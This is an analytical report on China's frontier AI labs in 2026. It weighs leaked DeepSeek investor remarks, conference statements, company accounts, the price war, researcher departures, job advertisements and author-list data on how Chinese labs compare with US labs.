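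The transcript is probably broadly genuine. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported its central message two months before the leak. The state-owned outlet Yicai also covered it, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). Bloomberg could not verify the text. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, cite people familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. The exact wording of any one answer is less certain, especially in translation.

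The meeting marked a change for Liang, who had said in 2024 that he had no short-term plans to raise money. The new round brought in more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan of his own, according to an article that Sinocism (2026) translated. The article describes the round as a break with his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization".

The working culture he described had changed less. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on the leaked minutes, reports that DeepSeek researchers rarely worked overtime. Management tried to limit assigned tasks to half of the researchers' time, and researchers could spend the rest on their own ideas if there was enough computing power. Liang argued that good research needs idle curiosity, which people under constant pressure don't have.

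According to The Low Down's translation, Liang also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on data labelling, preparing and checking the examples that a model learns from. He said that high-quality labelling cost as much in China as in the United States, and that Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only about six months. Zhang had given a similar account a month earlier. He had once expected cheap labour to give China an advantage in data, but found that American companies could hire people all over the world and still got better data.

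Their agreement is some of the strongest evidence in this testimony, because one had left ByteDance, the other ran a competitor, and neither had an obvious reason to invent a weakness in data. Their agreement also suggests that part of the gap doesn't come directly from the chip shortage. Liang expected Chinese labs to have largely solved the problem within a year, but he had investors to reassure. He was also inconsistent about the cause, saying in one answer that DeepSeek lacked the capital to label data on an American scale and in another that the bottleneck was time and had little to do with capital.

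ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's founder expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, with China supplying cheaper AI to the world. He told investors that DeepSeek might do better than American companies on cost and perhaps on products. He also thought China had far too many companies building the same kind of model and expected only three or four to remain in serious competition. That forecast helped his case, because he was asking the investors to back DeepSeek as one of the survivors.

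Liang still hoped to move beyond imitation. His main research goal was continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after its training ends. He admitted that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but none that worked, and said nobody else had solved it either. He wanted DeepSeek's next model to be useful first to the company's own researchers, so they could build the one after it faster.

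### The AGI-Next meeting

Several of DeepSeek's competitors had discussed the gap in public a few months earlier at AGI-Next, a conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The speakers included people from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, but DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives a shortened translation of the event, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) translates the panel discussion.

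Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, gave the best-known warning in his opening talk. He said some people looked at the latest Chinese open-source releases and thought China had overtaken the United States. In ChinaTalk's translation, he answered that "our gap might still be widening", because most American models were closed. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying only that the gap "may not have narrowed". Tang hedged in both versions, so neither supports a headline saying he had found a growing gap.

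Tang warned against judging the race by open models alone. His warning doesn't apply to every closed model, because outsiders such as Epoch AI can test those that are on sale. It is stronger for models that American labs had built but not yet released, though he had no inside view of those. His gloomy remarks are more credible because Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and they were unlikely to please its new shareholders. But he also suggested that the government could do more to give researchers time for real innovation, and a wide gap strengthens that case.

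In the panel discussion, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question. Pressed for a number, he said 20 percent and added that this was "already very optimistic". The two translations agree. Particle News' *Chinese AI leaders see less than 20% chance of overtaking US* changed his answer to a chance below 20 percent that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Google DeepMind. "At most 20 percent" is a fair reading of his tone, but he did not say "below", and he was estimating the chance of leading the world, not of surpassing any particular competitor.

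It also left open whether the lag would change, since a Chinese lab could cut its lag from seven months to one and still not be the world leader.

Lin's main reason was that he thought the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of theirs into research for the next generation of models, while his own team used "the vast majority" of its computing power to meet delivery requirements. He was in a good position to know how Alibaba used its chips, but he could only estimate how OpenAI used its own.

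His description may not fit every Chinese lab. Xu heard on the spring trip that some labs spent half or more of their computing power on experiments, and Liang wanted most of DeepSeek's resources to go to research. Alibaba has a large cloud business with many customers. A chip shortage can therefore slow labs in different ways, leaving one with little time for experiments and another with few chips for a large training run.

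Lin also blamed caution. He said wealthy Americans had invested in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, while wealthy Chinese people preferred safe investments. He thought younger researchers were becoming bolder. Scarcity might even help, he said, by forcing engineers to design models and hardware together, which a rich lab has less reason to do. But he admitted that he had missed a chance to do this in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked him what kind of model to plan for in three years' time. He wouldn't commit himself, and the design he was already using turned out to be the right answer.

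### A more optimistic view from Tencent

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, disagreed with Lin's forecast. He thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "actually quite high", because Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others discover and often improve on parts of it, as they had with electric cars. His comparison carries unusual weight because he had worked in both countries. But this was his first public appearance for Tencent, and a hopeful message could help the company recruit.

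Yao was optimistic, but he said China would have to overcome its limits in chipmaking, and its AI companies would need business customers, at home or abroad, who were willing to pay more. He also wanted more people to take risks on unproven ideas. He said Chinese researchers readily took on pre-training because others had shown that it worked, but were less willing to explore long-term memory or continual learning. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI.

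Yao and Lin largely agreed on the obstacles, but Yao had more faith in fast imitation, which Lin doubted would be enough to take the lead.

Yao was less willing than Lin to explain the gap by national character. He said the differences among American labs might be larger than those between American and Chinese ones. He also said OpenAI had started this work a year earlier, which might explain part of the difference in research culture. He did think Chinese labs were generally too concerned with rankings, and he praised DeepSeek for caring more about how a model performs in real use. This supports Zhang's description of benchmark pressure, although Yao was speaking as a competitor of ByteDance.

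### What they tell different audiences

Chinese lab leaders and researchers have voiced doubts about their work both at home and to foreigners. Tang and Lin gave their warnings in Chinese at a conference in Beijing, and Zhang was just as gloomy in English on a foreign podcast. Afraw's anonymous engineer told a foreign writer that people in Chinese AI were often overconfident. He thought they underestimated Silicon Valley's talent and that Chinese products were still less reliable. He was equally critical of Americans who dismissed Chinese advances as theft.

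Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has spoken to several audiences, usually with a company or model to promote. In a Chinese interview in February 2024, he described Moonshot as a mixture of OpenAI's technical idealism and ByteDance's approach to business, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. In a mostly technical talk at AGI-Next, he claimed that Kimi K2 had beaten OpenAI on major benchmarks. Before Kimi K3 came out, he told China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, that Chinese firms increasingly saw themselves as drivers of structural change (*Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*).

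But when foreign developers on Reddit asked Yang in November 2025 about a rumour that training Kimi K2 Thinking had cost only $4.6 million, he told them the number wasn't official, zhangxinyue (2025) reports. When Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, it said the model's performance was approaching that of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Any developer could soon test that claim, so exaggerating would have been risky.

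Lab leaders and researchers cited a shortage of computing power to every kind of audience. This explanation is convenient because it excuses a lag and supports requests for money and chips, but Zhang, who no longer worked for a company that needed either, also gave it as a main cause.

The leaders also defined success differently. Lin was estimating the chance that a Chinese company would be the best in the world. Liang told investors that DeepSeek could prosper while the United States stayed ahead in capability, because DeepSeek could sell a model nearly as good at a lower price.

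## What press reports and company filings show about competition

Liang's low-price strategy depends on what his competitors charge and on whether he can keep the people who build his models. The most reliable evidence about this competition comes from the audited annual results of two start-ups, Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax, which must publish them because their shares are listed in Hong Kong. Alibaba and Tencent also publish accounts, but these combine AI with shopping, games and many other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance are private, and most of what outsiders know about their income, pay and staff departures comes from journalists who don't name their sources.

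### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

Both start-ups more than doubled their revenue in 2025, and both lost several times what they took in. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*, gives their results:

| 2025 | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $79 million | $104.8 million |
| Growth over 2024 | 159% | 132% |
| Loss | $250 million (adjusted) | $680 million |
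| Loss per dollar of revenue | $3.16 | $6.49 |

The two losses are not directly comparable because Z.ai's is its total loss, while MiniMax's is an "adjusted" loss, which leaves out items the company considers unrepresentative of its business. Companies choose these items themselves and often exclude pay in shares. The table therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the two losses.

Z.ai's research spending rose by 45 percent, which Gordon names as the main reason for its loss. Revenue grew much faster, but from a far smaller base, so the loss still widened. The annual totals don't show how much of the research money went to computing power or salaries. MiniMax earned 70 percent of its revenue outside China, so its growth is weak evidence of how much Chinese customers will pay.

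### Money at Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached about $300 million in June 2026, up from roughly $200 million in April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying one month's income from subscriptions and other regular payments by 12, so Moonshot was taking in about $25 million a month by June but had not earned $300 million in any year. The figure is unaudited and isn't comparable to Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025, but it suggests that Moonshot was growing very fast even before Kimi K3 came out. Less than two days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of computing capacity.

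DeepSeek's finances are known only through its fundraising. In April 2026, the press was reporting a raise of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By mid-June the valuation had passed $50 billion, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights.

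DeepSeek's second funding round, which Fan and Li had reported as suspended in July, went ahead in the autumn. TMTPost, citing foreign press reports based on unnamed sources, said the company raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). Technology companies supplied 41.9 percent of the money, state-owned investors 27 percent and venture capital firms 26.5 percent. It was the largest venture round yet for a Chinese AI company, but DeepSeek's two rounds together came to about $23 billion, while Anthropic had raised $30 billion in a single round in February.

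### How the price war works

The price war began in 2024 with DeepSeek's open-weight V2. Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can charge, because any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it. If the developer charges much more than the cost of chips and electricity, customers can switch to another seller or run the model themselves. The maker of a closed model has no competitors selling the same model, so it can add the cost of its research to the price. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, contrasts open-weight developers with Anthropic in this way in Gordon (2026), *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

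ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, all larger companies, responded to V2 by cutting their own prices. They can afford to earn little from a model if it brings customers to their other businesses. A person close to Alibaba's cloud division said the company expects models to become infrastructure and wants to make its money by selling computing power (Lu, 2026, *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*). A start-up that sells little besides access to its models has to compete with those prices without the other income.

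Gordon reports that Chinese AI companies accept thin margins to win market share and to make their models a standard. In June 2026, DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75 percent. In *Forget the Leaderboard*, Tech Buzz China (2026) interprets the cut mainly as a way to prove that Chinese chips and storage can serve a large model at scale. Low prices can also reflect lower costs. Electricity is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States, and labs short of chips have had to design models that need less computing. Outsiders don't know what each model costs to run, so they can't tell how much of a low price comes from efficiency and how much from accepting less profit.

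The prices that Gordon gives for July 2026 show how far apart the models are. Suppose a company needs ten million tokens of output a month, which is about 7.5 million words:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of ten million | Output for $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $500.00 | 10 million tokens |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $150.00 | 33 million tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $44.00 | 114 million tokens |
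| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $8.70 | 575 million tokens |

Models write different amounts of text for the same job, so comparing prices per token can be misleading. If K3 used three times as many tokens as Fable, it would cost $450, and the saving would shrink from 70 percent to 10. Customers also pay for the text a model reads and for failed attempts. CAISI compared the cost of finished tasks before DeepSeek's June price cut and found V4 cheaper than a small American model on most tests but not all. But Fable's price is 57 times V4 Pro's, and no plausible difference in length would cancel that out, so a customer who can use either model for a simple job will save a great deal with V4 Pro.

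K3 also costs 17 times as much as V4 Pro, so a Chinese lab with a stronger model can charge far more than its cheapest domestic competitor. By April 2026, Alibaba, Z.ai and Baidu had all raised prices for models and cloud services, and Alibaba and Z.ai had kept some of their newest models closed, at least at first. Gordon links these changes to pressure to earn money.

### Whether "involution" fits

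*Neijuan*, or involution, is a Chinese term for competition that keeps intensifying while the competitors gain little from it. Ming Liao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong applied the word to AI in a 2025 panel discussion, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*. Liao doubted that China needed so many language models and robotics start-ups, but thought any company that survived could be a very strong competitor globally.

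"Involution" describes AI sales in China poorly, because companies are dividing up a growing market. In the classic case of involution, everyone works harder for a share of the same total. China's data regulator says the country processed 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, 1,400 times the 100 billion a day it processed at the start of 2024. Some of that growth comes from cheap or free use, but Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot all report fast-rising revenue as well.

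The idea of involution fits profits better, since Z.ai's loss grew in a year when its revenue more than doubled. But a company that sells below its running costs loses more with every new customer, while one that spends heavily on research can spread that cost over more customers as it grows. Gordon's account suggests that Z.ai's loss came from research. American AI companies also face the question of how to make money from their models, so losses alone don't set the Chinese industry apart as involuted.

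The strongest argument for using the word comes from the research, where many labs pay to train similar models and none keeps the lead for long. By mid-July, Z.ai's shares had risen more than 1,100 percent. At times investors valued the company at over $127 billion, about 1,200 times its revenue for the previous year. Then Moonshot launched K3, and Z.ai's shares fell 40 percent in two days. DeepSeek's V4 had already caused the shares of both Z.ai and MiniMax to fall about 9 percent in April, although J.P. Morgan's analysts called that an overreaction. They thought V4 had shown that Huawei's chips could serve a large model, which would help every Chinese lab short of computing power.

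By Tech Buzz China's count, two of the 12 labs it follows had stopped competing at the frontier by May 2026. Baichuan turned to health care, and Alibaba took over the model and infrastructure teams of the start-up 01.AI.

### Lin Junyang's exit from Alibaba

Labs compete for researchers as well as customers. Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen's technical work since 2022, resigned on 3 March 2026. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, resigned within a day of him, and Hui Binyuan, who led work on coding models, had left for Meta in January. Lin gave no public explanation, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026).

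Most published explanations of Lin's resignation as Qwen's tech lead come from three Chinese outlets, LatePost, 36Kr and Yicai, and their unnamed sources. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* translates the LatePost and 36Kr reports. LatePost tied the resignation to a reorganisation of Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research arm that included Qwen. Qwen had its own teams for pre-training, post-training and the computing systems behind them, and it had expanded into images and speech, where other Tongyi teams already worked. The lab planned to split Qwen by function and merge the parts with those other teams. The plan would have reduced Lin's responsibilities, and it conflicted with his view that the stages of model-building should be more tightly integrated.

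LatePost also reported that some executives thought Qwen 3.5, released in February, was a "half-finished product", while others asked whether free models were costing Alibaba sales of paid access. Their concern had some basis. According to figures Lu cites from the research firm IDC, Alibaba held 27 percent of China's market for AI cloud services in the first half of 2025, while ByteDance's Volcano Engine, which relied on closed models, held 49.2 percent.

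Lu's explanation relies on a single insider, who blamed Alibaba's "racehorse" system, in which several teams work on the same important project at once. The insider said Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a well-known AI scholar who reported to the same boss, and would soon be competing with Zhou Hao, a newcomer from Google DeepMind. This is compatible with LatePost's explanation, because a reorganisation that brought in another leader at Lin's level would have both reduced his role and given him a new rival.

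Alibaba's management denied that internal politics played any part in the departure of Qwen's tech lead. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English adaptation of 36Kr's report, describes an emergency staff meeting on 4 March. Executives said they were expanding Qwen and would give it more resources. Jiang Fang, the chief people officer, admitted that the company had communicated the changes badly. Staff then asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while their own team was short of chips and permission to hire. Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the team had long worked with limited resources and attributed the difference to historical factors.

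The shortage is the best-supported part of the story because a senior manager admitted it in front of his staff. It also fits Lin's remark in January that his team had little computing power left for research. The core Qwen team had just over 100 people, while ByteDance's Seed reportedly had nearly 2,000. The gap is smaller if one includes the rest of Tongyi, which brings the number of people working on models at Alibaba to a few hundred.

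On 5 March Alibaba confirmed Lin's departure in a letter to staff. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) reports that the company set up a group under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, and two technology chiefs to draw on company-wide resources. Wu promised to keep publishing open models, and Zhou Hao took over the post-training work, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Later that month, Alibaba brought five AI units under Wu's direct oversight.

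An investor told 36Kr that Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year if Lin's group left. Fortune (2026) reports that by early August, five months later, Alibaba said its new flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, had narrowly beaten Kimi K3 on key benchmarks. A company that had lost a year would probably not have had a model that could compete with K3 by then, though these were Alibaba's own results and Qwen might have progressed faster without the upheaval. The forecast also assumed that a large group would leave, while reports name only a few senior people and mention several younger researchers.

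Lin later founded his own lab. Tencent reportedly invested $20 million in it, and the Shanghai government is also an investor, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*.

### DeepSeek's losses of researchers

DeepSeek's technical report for V4 marks ten of its nearly 300 contributors as having left the company, according to TechNode (2026). That is only about 3 percent, but the count omits anyone who left before working on V4 and doesn't distinguish junior engineers from leading researchers. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily counted at least five core researchers who had left since the second half of 2025. They moved to Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*.

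Several of those who left had worked on DeepSeek's best-known models. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to V3, went to Xiaomi to lead its MiMo models. Guo Daya, a core author of the R1 reasoning model, joined ByteDance. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, a second-hand summary of a longer article, reports that Tencent hired Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model. It also reports that more people chose to stay than leave, which is consistent with the small share of names marked as having left in the V4 report.

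LatePost's unnamed sources put Guo's total compensation at up to 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year on average, depending on the value of his stock options, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026). Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied online rumours of an annual salary close to that sum. He said everyone who joined Seed got cash and options on the standard terms, with the options vesting over four years (Yicai Global, 2026).

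The two statements only partly conflict, because Li denied a salary and special conditions, while LatePost described a package whose value depended on options. A standard contract can still be worth a lot if it includes enough options. The 100 million yuan figure is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted, and it is a poor guide to what Chinese labs usually pay.

Chinese AI companies poach researchers from one another. *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up*, by Osawa, Liu and Yang, describes ByteDance as a target for Tencent. Companies use contracts to limit poaching. An AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's site says Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete clause after Zhou Chang, a former head of its model work, moved to ByteDance in 2024. DeepSeek reportedly required investors in its first funding round to promise not to recruit its staff or encourage them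 to start competing companies. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) attributes this to a media platform affiliated with 36Kr, and DeepSeek has not commented publicly. The condition would make sense, because some of the technology companies that could invest in DeepSeek also want its researchers.

GMT Eight adds that the departures reportedly helped persuade Liang to raise outside money. A funding round sets a price for a company's shares, which helps the company compete with offers that include stock options, like ByteDance's.

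### Working hours and foreign travel

Press reports add very little to the conflicting accounts of working hours that visitors and researchers gave, and company financial statements don't record hours. KrASIA quotes Yuchen Jin, chief technology officer of the American company Hyperbolic Labs, who recalled that Qwen staff were still online at six in the morning, Beijing time, when the two companies launched a model together. People in most software companies might stay up for a launch, especially with a partner in another time zone, so the story isn't evidence of the hours Qwen staff worked in an ordinary week.

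The evidence on foreign travel is also thin. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* mentions travel curbs on DeepSeek's staff, but gives no source and doesn't say which employees they cover or who imposed them. There is a more specific report about Manus, which made a popular AI agent, moved its legal base to Singapore and then sold itself to Meta for about $2 billion. Gordon cites a Financial Times report that two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, are under an exit ban.

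The Manus case suggests that Beijing will stop particular people from leaving the country after a sale it dislikes, but it does not establish a general rule for researchers. Hui's move from Qwen to Meta in January 2026 suggests that no blanket ban then kept senior staff from joining American companies. Restrictions may have tightened since, and press reports may miss some of them because researchers who need official permission to travel have little reason to complain to reporters.

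### Whether many rivals make the field stronger

Gul argues that the number of Chinese labs is an advantage because the field has "no single point of failure". If one or two companies fail badly, others can keep China at the frontier. Different companies can also lead in different areas, as ByteDance does with its video generator, Seedance. Having many labs also makes it harder for foreign observers to guess where the next strong model will come from.

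Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Z.ai and Moonshot built the models that drew the most attention that summer, while DeepSeek was losing researchers and Alibaba was reorganising Qwen. Most of the researchers who left one Chinese lab went to another, so their skills stayed in China. GMT Eight reports that since Luo joined Xiaomi, its models have overtaken DeepSeek's on several benchmarks.

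The objection to having so many labs is that they divide up chips and people that are already scarce. The analyst Grace Shao told Gordon that the labs are short of computing power, capital and talent, and that many are cautious with their resources as a result. Qwen's staff complained about this division of chips when they saw Alibaba sell chip time to outside start-ups. The division is also very uneven. ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tech Buzz China, while Alibaba's capital spending on all its businesses was $17 billion in 2025.

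An invented example shows how the disagreement depends on whether additional labs have to share existing resources. Suppose three labs each have an independent 30 percent chance of building a frontier model in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. With ten such labs, it rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. But if the ten labs have to share the resources of the three, and each lab's chance falls to 9 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61 percent, slightly lower than with three labs.

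More rivals therefore help only if a lab with a third of the chips keeps more than a third of its chance of success. That may hold for a new training method that a small team can test with few chips. Chinese labs also reuse the methods that others publish, so they don't all have to make the same discovery. The condition is less likely to hold for very large training runs, which a lab with too few chips can't do.

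The example also assumes that the labs fail independently, but some dangers threaten them all. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. If such a shock had a one-in-five chance of stopping every lab, the overall chance of success could not exceed 80 percent, however many labs there were. The labs also share investors. Alibaba has backed five of the 12 labs that Tech Buzz China follows, including Moonshot, so a financial crisis at one large company could affect several of its competitors.

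Gul's argument therefore applies best to mistakes inside a single company, such as a badly handled reorganisation, and much less well to a shortage of chips. Not all the rivals he lists are at the frontier, since Baichuan had already turned to health care. If more start-ups drop out and money keeps going to a few large labs, China will lose some of the insurance he describes, but each remaining lab will have more chips and researchers.

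## What job advertisements and author lists show about staff

Chinese labs compete for a limited supply of researchers. Outsiders can learn something about these researchers from job advertisements and the author lists on technical papers. Labs don't publish these to impress visitors, and anyone can repeat the count, so they are a useful check on the claim by visitors and founders that young people trained in China do much of the core work.

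### What the labs advertise for

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected the openings listed by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba on 23 June 2026. They recorded where each job was and how much experience it required, and noted which kinds of product each company was hiring for:

| Area | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax | Z.ai | ByteDance | Alibaba |
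|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Role-play and companions | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Image and video generation | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Speech | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI for science | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robotics | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Wearables and other hardware | – | – | – | – | yes | yes |
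| Cars | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

Wu and colleagues conclude that start-ups concentrate on language models, while the large platform companies can afford a wider range of research. That is true of DeepSeek and Moonshot, but Z.ai was hiring in six of the eight areas, only one fewer than ByteDance. A lack of job advertisements in an area is also weak evidence that a company has no plans there, because it may already have a team, as Epoch AI cautions.

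American labs differ from one another in much the same way. Denain and Hutcheson found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were hiring for robotics and consumer devices, while Anthropic was mostly improving its existing products.

The ads for sales staff can be checked against company accounts. Most of Z.ai's sales openings were for selling to businesses, and 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, had 16 openings in San Francisco. Both companies' ads match their business, which is some reason to trust the ads on subjects the accounts don't cover.

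Of the ads that gave a location, 63 percent named Beijing, and 93 percent named Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. In the United States, about 85 percent of the openings at frontier labs were in San Francisco.

### Chips, data, safety and pay

ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its models on Nvidia chips using Nvidia's software. In another ad, it preferred applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues think the company's largest models are 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. They relied on judgement because the ads don't give the number of chips of each kind a company has. Meituan, which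 was not in the study, is reportedly an exception.

MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also recruiting people to build or run their own data centres. Wu and colleagues found no job ads that mentioned renting computing power abroad, but a company has little reason to disclose such a sensitive arrangement there.

Their study gives no figures for data jobs, safety jobs or salaries, but individual ads give some idea of the data work. According to The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), DeepSeek wanted data engineers who could design difficult test tasks for coding agents. One project required people who could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. DeepSeek also asked applicants for agent-building jobs to have experience with tools such as Claude Code, which supports what visitors heard about Chinese labs using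 Claude.

At least one American lab also hires for in-house data work. Denain and Hutcheson counted 27 openings at xAI for people who produce or label training data. They found no dedicated labelling jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, which tend to use outside suppliers or recruit less visibly.

The job ads contain little information about safety research. DeepSeek's hacking project could help defenders find flaws before criminals do, but the company doesn't explain the project's purpose in the ad, and the skills it lists are those of an attacker.

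Information on pay is just as scarce. In July 2025, the Hangzhou government (2025) carried a report that DeepSeek had more than 40 technical openings on the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin. The lowest salary was 200,000 yuan a year, about $28,000, for an engineer working on the software that users run. When DeepSeek advertised 17 jobs the following March, mostly related to agents, it gave no salaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026). The disputed pay package that ByteDance reportedly gave one former DeepSeek researcher was worth up to 500 times the lowest salary in the 2025 listings, so advertised pay is a poor guide to what leading researchers earn.

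Demand for people who can build agents was rising across China. The Shanghai government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026) cites data from the recruitment company Zhaopin, which had 455 percent more ads for such jobs in the three weeks after the Spring Festival than a year earlier.

### How much experience the labs want

The ads clearly support the claim that Chinese labs hire younger people. For technical jobs, the four American labs asked for an average of at least 5.5 years of experience, and the six Chinese companies asked for 1.6. Campus recruitment, which is aimed at students and new graduates, made up nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' engineering openings.

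The size of the difference depends on how one treats ads that give no number of years. Wu and colleagues counted campus ads as requiring zero years, and their notes are inconsistent about whether they counted other ads without a number as zero or left them out. Among ads that give a number, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years and the American average stays at 5.5. That comparison leaves out the campus ads, which are for beginners, so the true difference is probably between two and four years.

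Some of this hiring of beginners may reflect rules rather than what the labs believe about talent. The Chinese government presses universities to place their graduates through campus recruitment. Wu and colleagues add that an American company that recruited this way might break employment law. An ad also gives only the minimum experience required, and the person hired may have far more. The ads don't show whether beginners get important work. The evidence that they do comes from the visitors, who met student interns with the same access to computing power as permanent staff.

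DeepSeek, the lab best known for hiring young people, began to look for experienced staff as it grew. In June 2026, it announced that it would at least double every department (Liu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*). In September, it sought 150 engineers, preferably with two to ten years in the industry, to rebuild the systems behind its services and provide computing power for agents (Liu, *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*). These jobs show that a company with 129 million monthly users also needs people who have run large systems, but not that Liang had changed his mind about young researchers.

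The same recruitment drive shows why the number of ads is a bad measure of hiring. The 150 jobs fell into two main categories, yet Epoch's June count included only 47 DeepSeek ads in total. Denain and Hutcheson note that one ad may lead to one hire, ten or none. DeepSeek was struggling to fill its jobs. Chang reported in June that Cui Tianyi, who runs its new agent team, was interviewing candidates every day and still faced an acute shortage. The Strategist puts DeepSeek's staff at roughly 300 before the expansion. Z.ai had more than 800 by mid-2025, and Anthropic reportedly has about 2,500.

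### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

Author lists name people who have worked on a model. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue that links researchers to their publications and to the institutions named on them. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026, which adds the papers on DeepSeek V3.2 and V4.

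| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with a known history had spent their whole recorded careers in China. In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with American experience had spent only one year in the United States.

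The core group looks less home-grown than the rest. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people who worked on all five papers, and the update counts 31 on all seven, so they must be the same people. Only ten had never had a foreign affiliation.

But OpenAlex seems to confuse people with similar names, an easy mistake when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. It links DeepSeek's authors to Boston Children's Hospital, several drug companies and a fuel cell maker. It shows Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States, while Tech Buzz China, which traces careers one by one, finds no time in the United States in his. It also shows Wang Bingxuan settling in the United States, although he worked on all five of the early DeepSeek papers and then reportedly joined Tencent.

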